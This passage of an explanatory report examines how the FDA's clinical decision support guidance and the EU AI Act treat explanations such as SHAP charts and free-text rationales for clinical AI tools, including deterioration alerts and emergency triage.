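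An explanation mainly helps software meet the fourth criterion and cannot make up for failing another. A chest X-ray classifier is a device because it analyses an image, however good its heat map is. Prescience would have a similar problem if it analysed a continuous signal from the operating theatre's monitors, although the FDA says that routine vital signs taken at separate times generally do not count as a pattern.

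Software for urgent decisions can also fall outside the exclusion. The FDA does not consider software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance removed most of the language that made such software automatically fail the third criterion, and added language on time pressure to the fourth.

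The FDA illustrates the point with two versions of the same tool, both of which use a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The first predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events, and the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for it if it otherwise meets the criteria. The second predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and the FDA would regulate it as a device, even though the two versions might produce the same SHAP chart.

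A ward deterioration alert resembles the second version. The FDA also counts software as a device if it predicts in-hospital death from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. An alert such as eCARTv5, which predicts death or transfer within 24 hours, would therefore almost certainly count as a device, whether or not it gives reasons. Hospitals could still use it, but it would come under the FDA's oversight.

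### What counts as the basis of a recommendation

For slower decisions, such as whether a GP should refer a patient, the fourth criterion could depend on what the software shows. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the following information in plain language:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs the software needs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
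- how the developers built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies, including groups of patients for whom it is untested or unreliable
- information about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values

Most of this list is validation evidence, and much of it would be the same for every patient. Only the last item has to appear with each recommendation. A SHAP chart could help with that item by showing which of the patient's results moved the prediction most, but a standard chart doesn't show that a value is missing or that the model performs badly in similar patients. The list is closer to Ghassemi and colleagues' case for validation than to the idea that a chart of reasons makes a model reviewable.

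Clinicians can review some tools much more thoroughly. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* gives the example of CURB-65, a points score for pneumonia severity. A doctor can redo the arithmetic mentally, see when a patient falls outside the score's assumptions and justify departing from it. The review argues that no clinician, however well trained, can do this at the bedside for a gradient-boosted model with hundreds of features, and that SHAP only partly solves this problem. SHAP shows which features moved the output and in which direction, but not how the model combined them.

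The FDA's recommendations are less demanding. The agency asks for a summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic or methods, and accepts machine learning as one such approach. It also asks designers to avoid information overload, which favours a short summary over a full list of attributions. Developers may meet the criterion in other ways if a professional can still independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

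Free-text rationales fit this test poorly when one model writes reasons for another model's prediction, as GPT-4 did for Hou and Wang. A doctor reviewing GPT-4's arguments would see a medical case for the prediction, which may be useful, but not the basis on which the other model made it. A template filled with attributions fits the test better, as long as it does not present a contribution to the score as a fact about the patient's body.

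The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to do. The FDA's list does not include a test of whether clinicians review the basis for a recommendation or notice when the recommendation is wrong. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell even though heat maps showed the region that a biased model had used, so a display that lets people review a recommendation may not make them more likely to do so.

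### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates systems according to risk. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including triaging emergency patients.

Three articles of the Act as adopted in 2024 are relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "deployers", here hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. That qualification suggests that some high-risk systems may lawfully lack this ability. How much a hospital needs to interpret a risk score is a matter of judgement, and a well-validated score with clear instructions might be enough.

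Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits and to correctly interpret, ignore or override its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as something to take into account but doesn't name any.

A provider that supplies a SHAP chart for this purpose has reason to test it first, because readers in the experiment by Rago and colleagues often misunderstood SHAP's percentages. Text explanations need the same caution because they can increase agreement with wrong advice. The duty to guard against automation bias is in effect a duty to guard against this kind of over-reliance.

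Article 86 gives people, such as patients, the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A doctor could explain in a conversation or a letter that the software gave a high risk score, that the doctor examined the patient, and which findings led to the decision. A list of SHAP values would omit most of this information.

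The right to an explanation covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient may therefore have this right after emergency triage but not after an alert from a ward monitoring system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Duties for the uses in Annex III, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. A triage tool that is also a medical device may fall into both categories, so its provider would be unwise to plan for the later date without legal advice.
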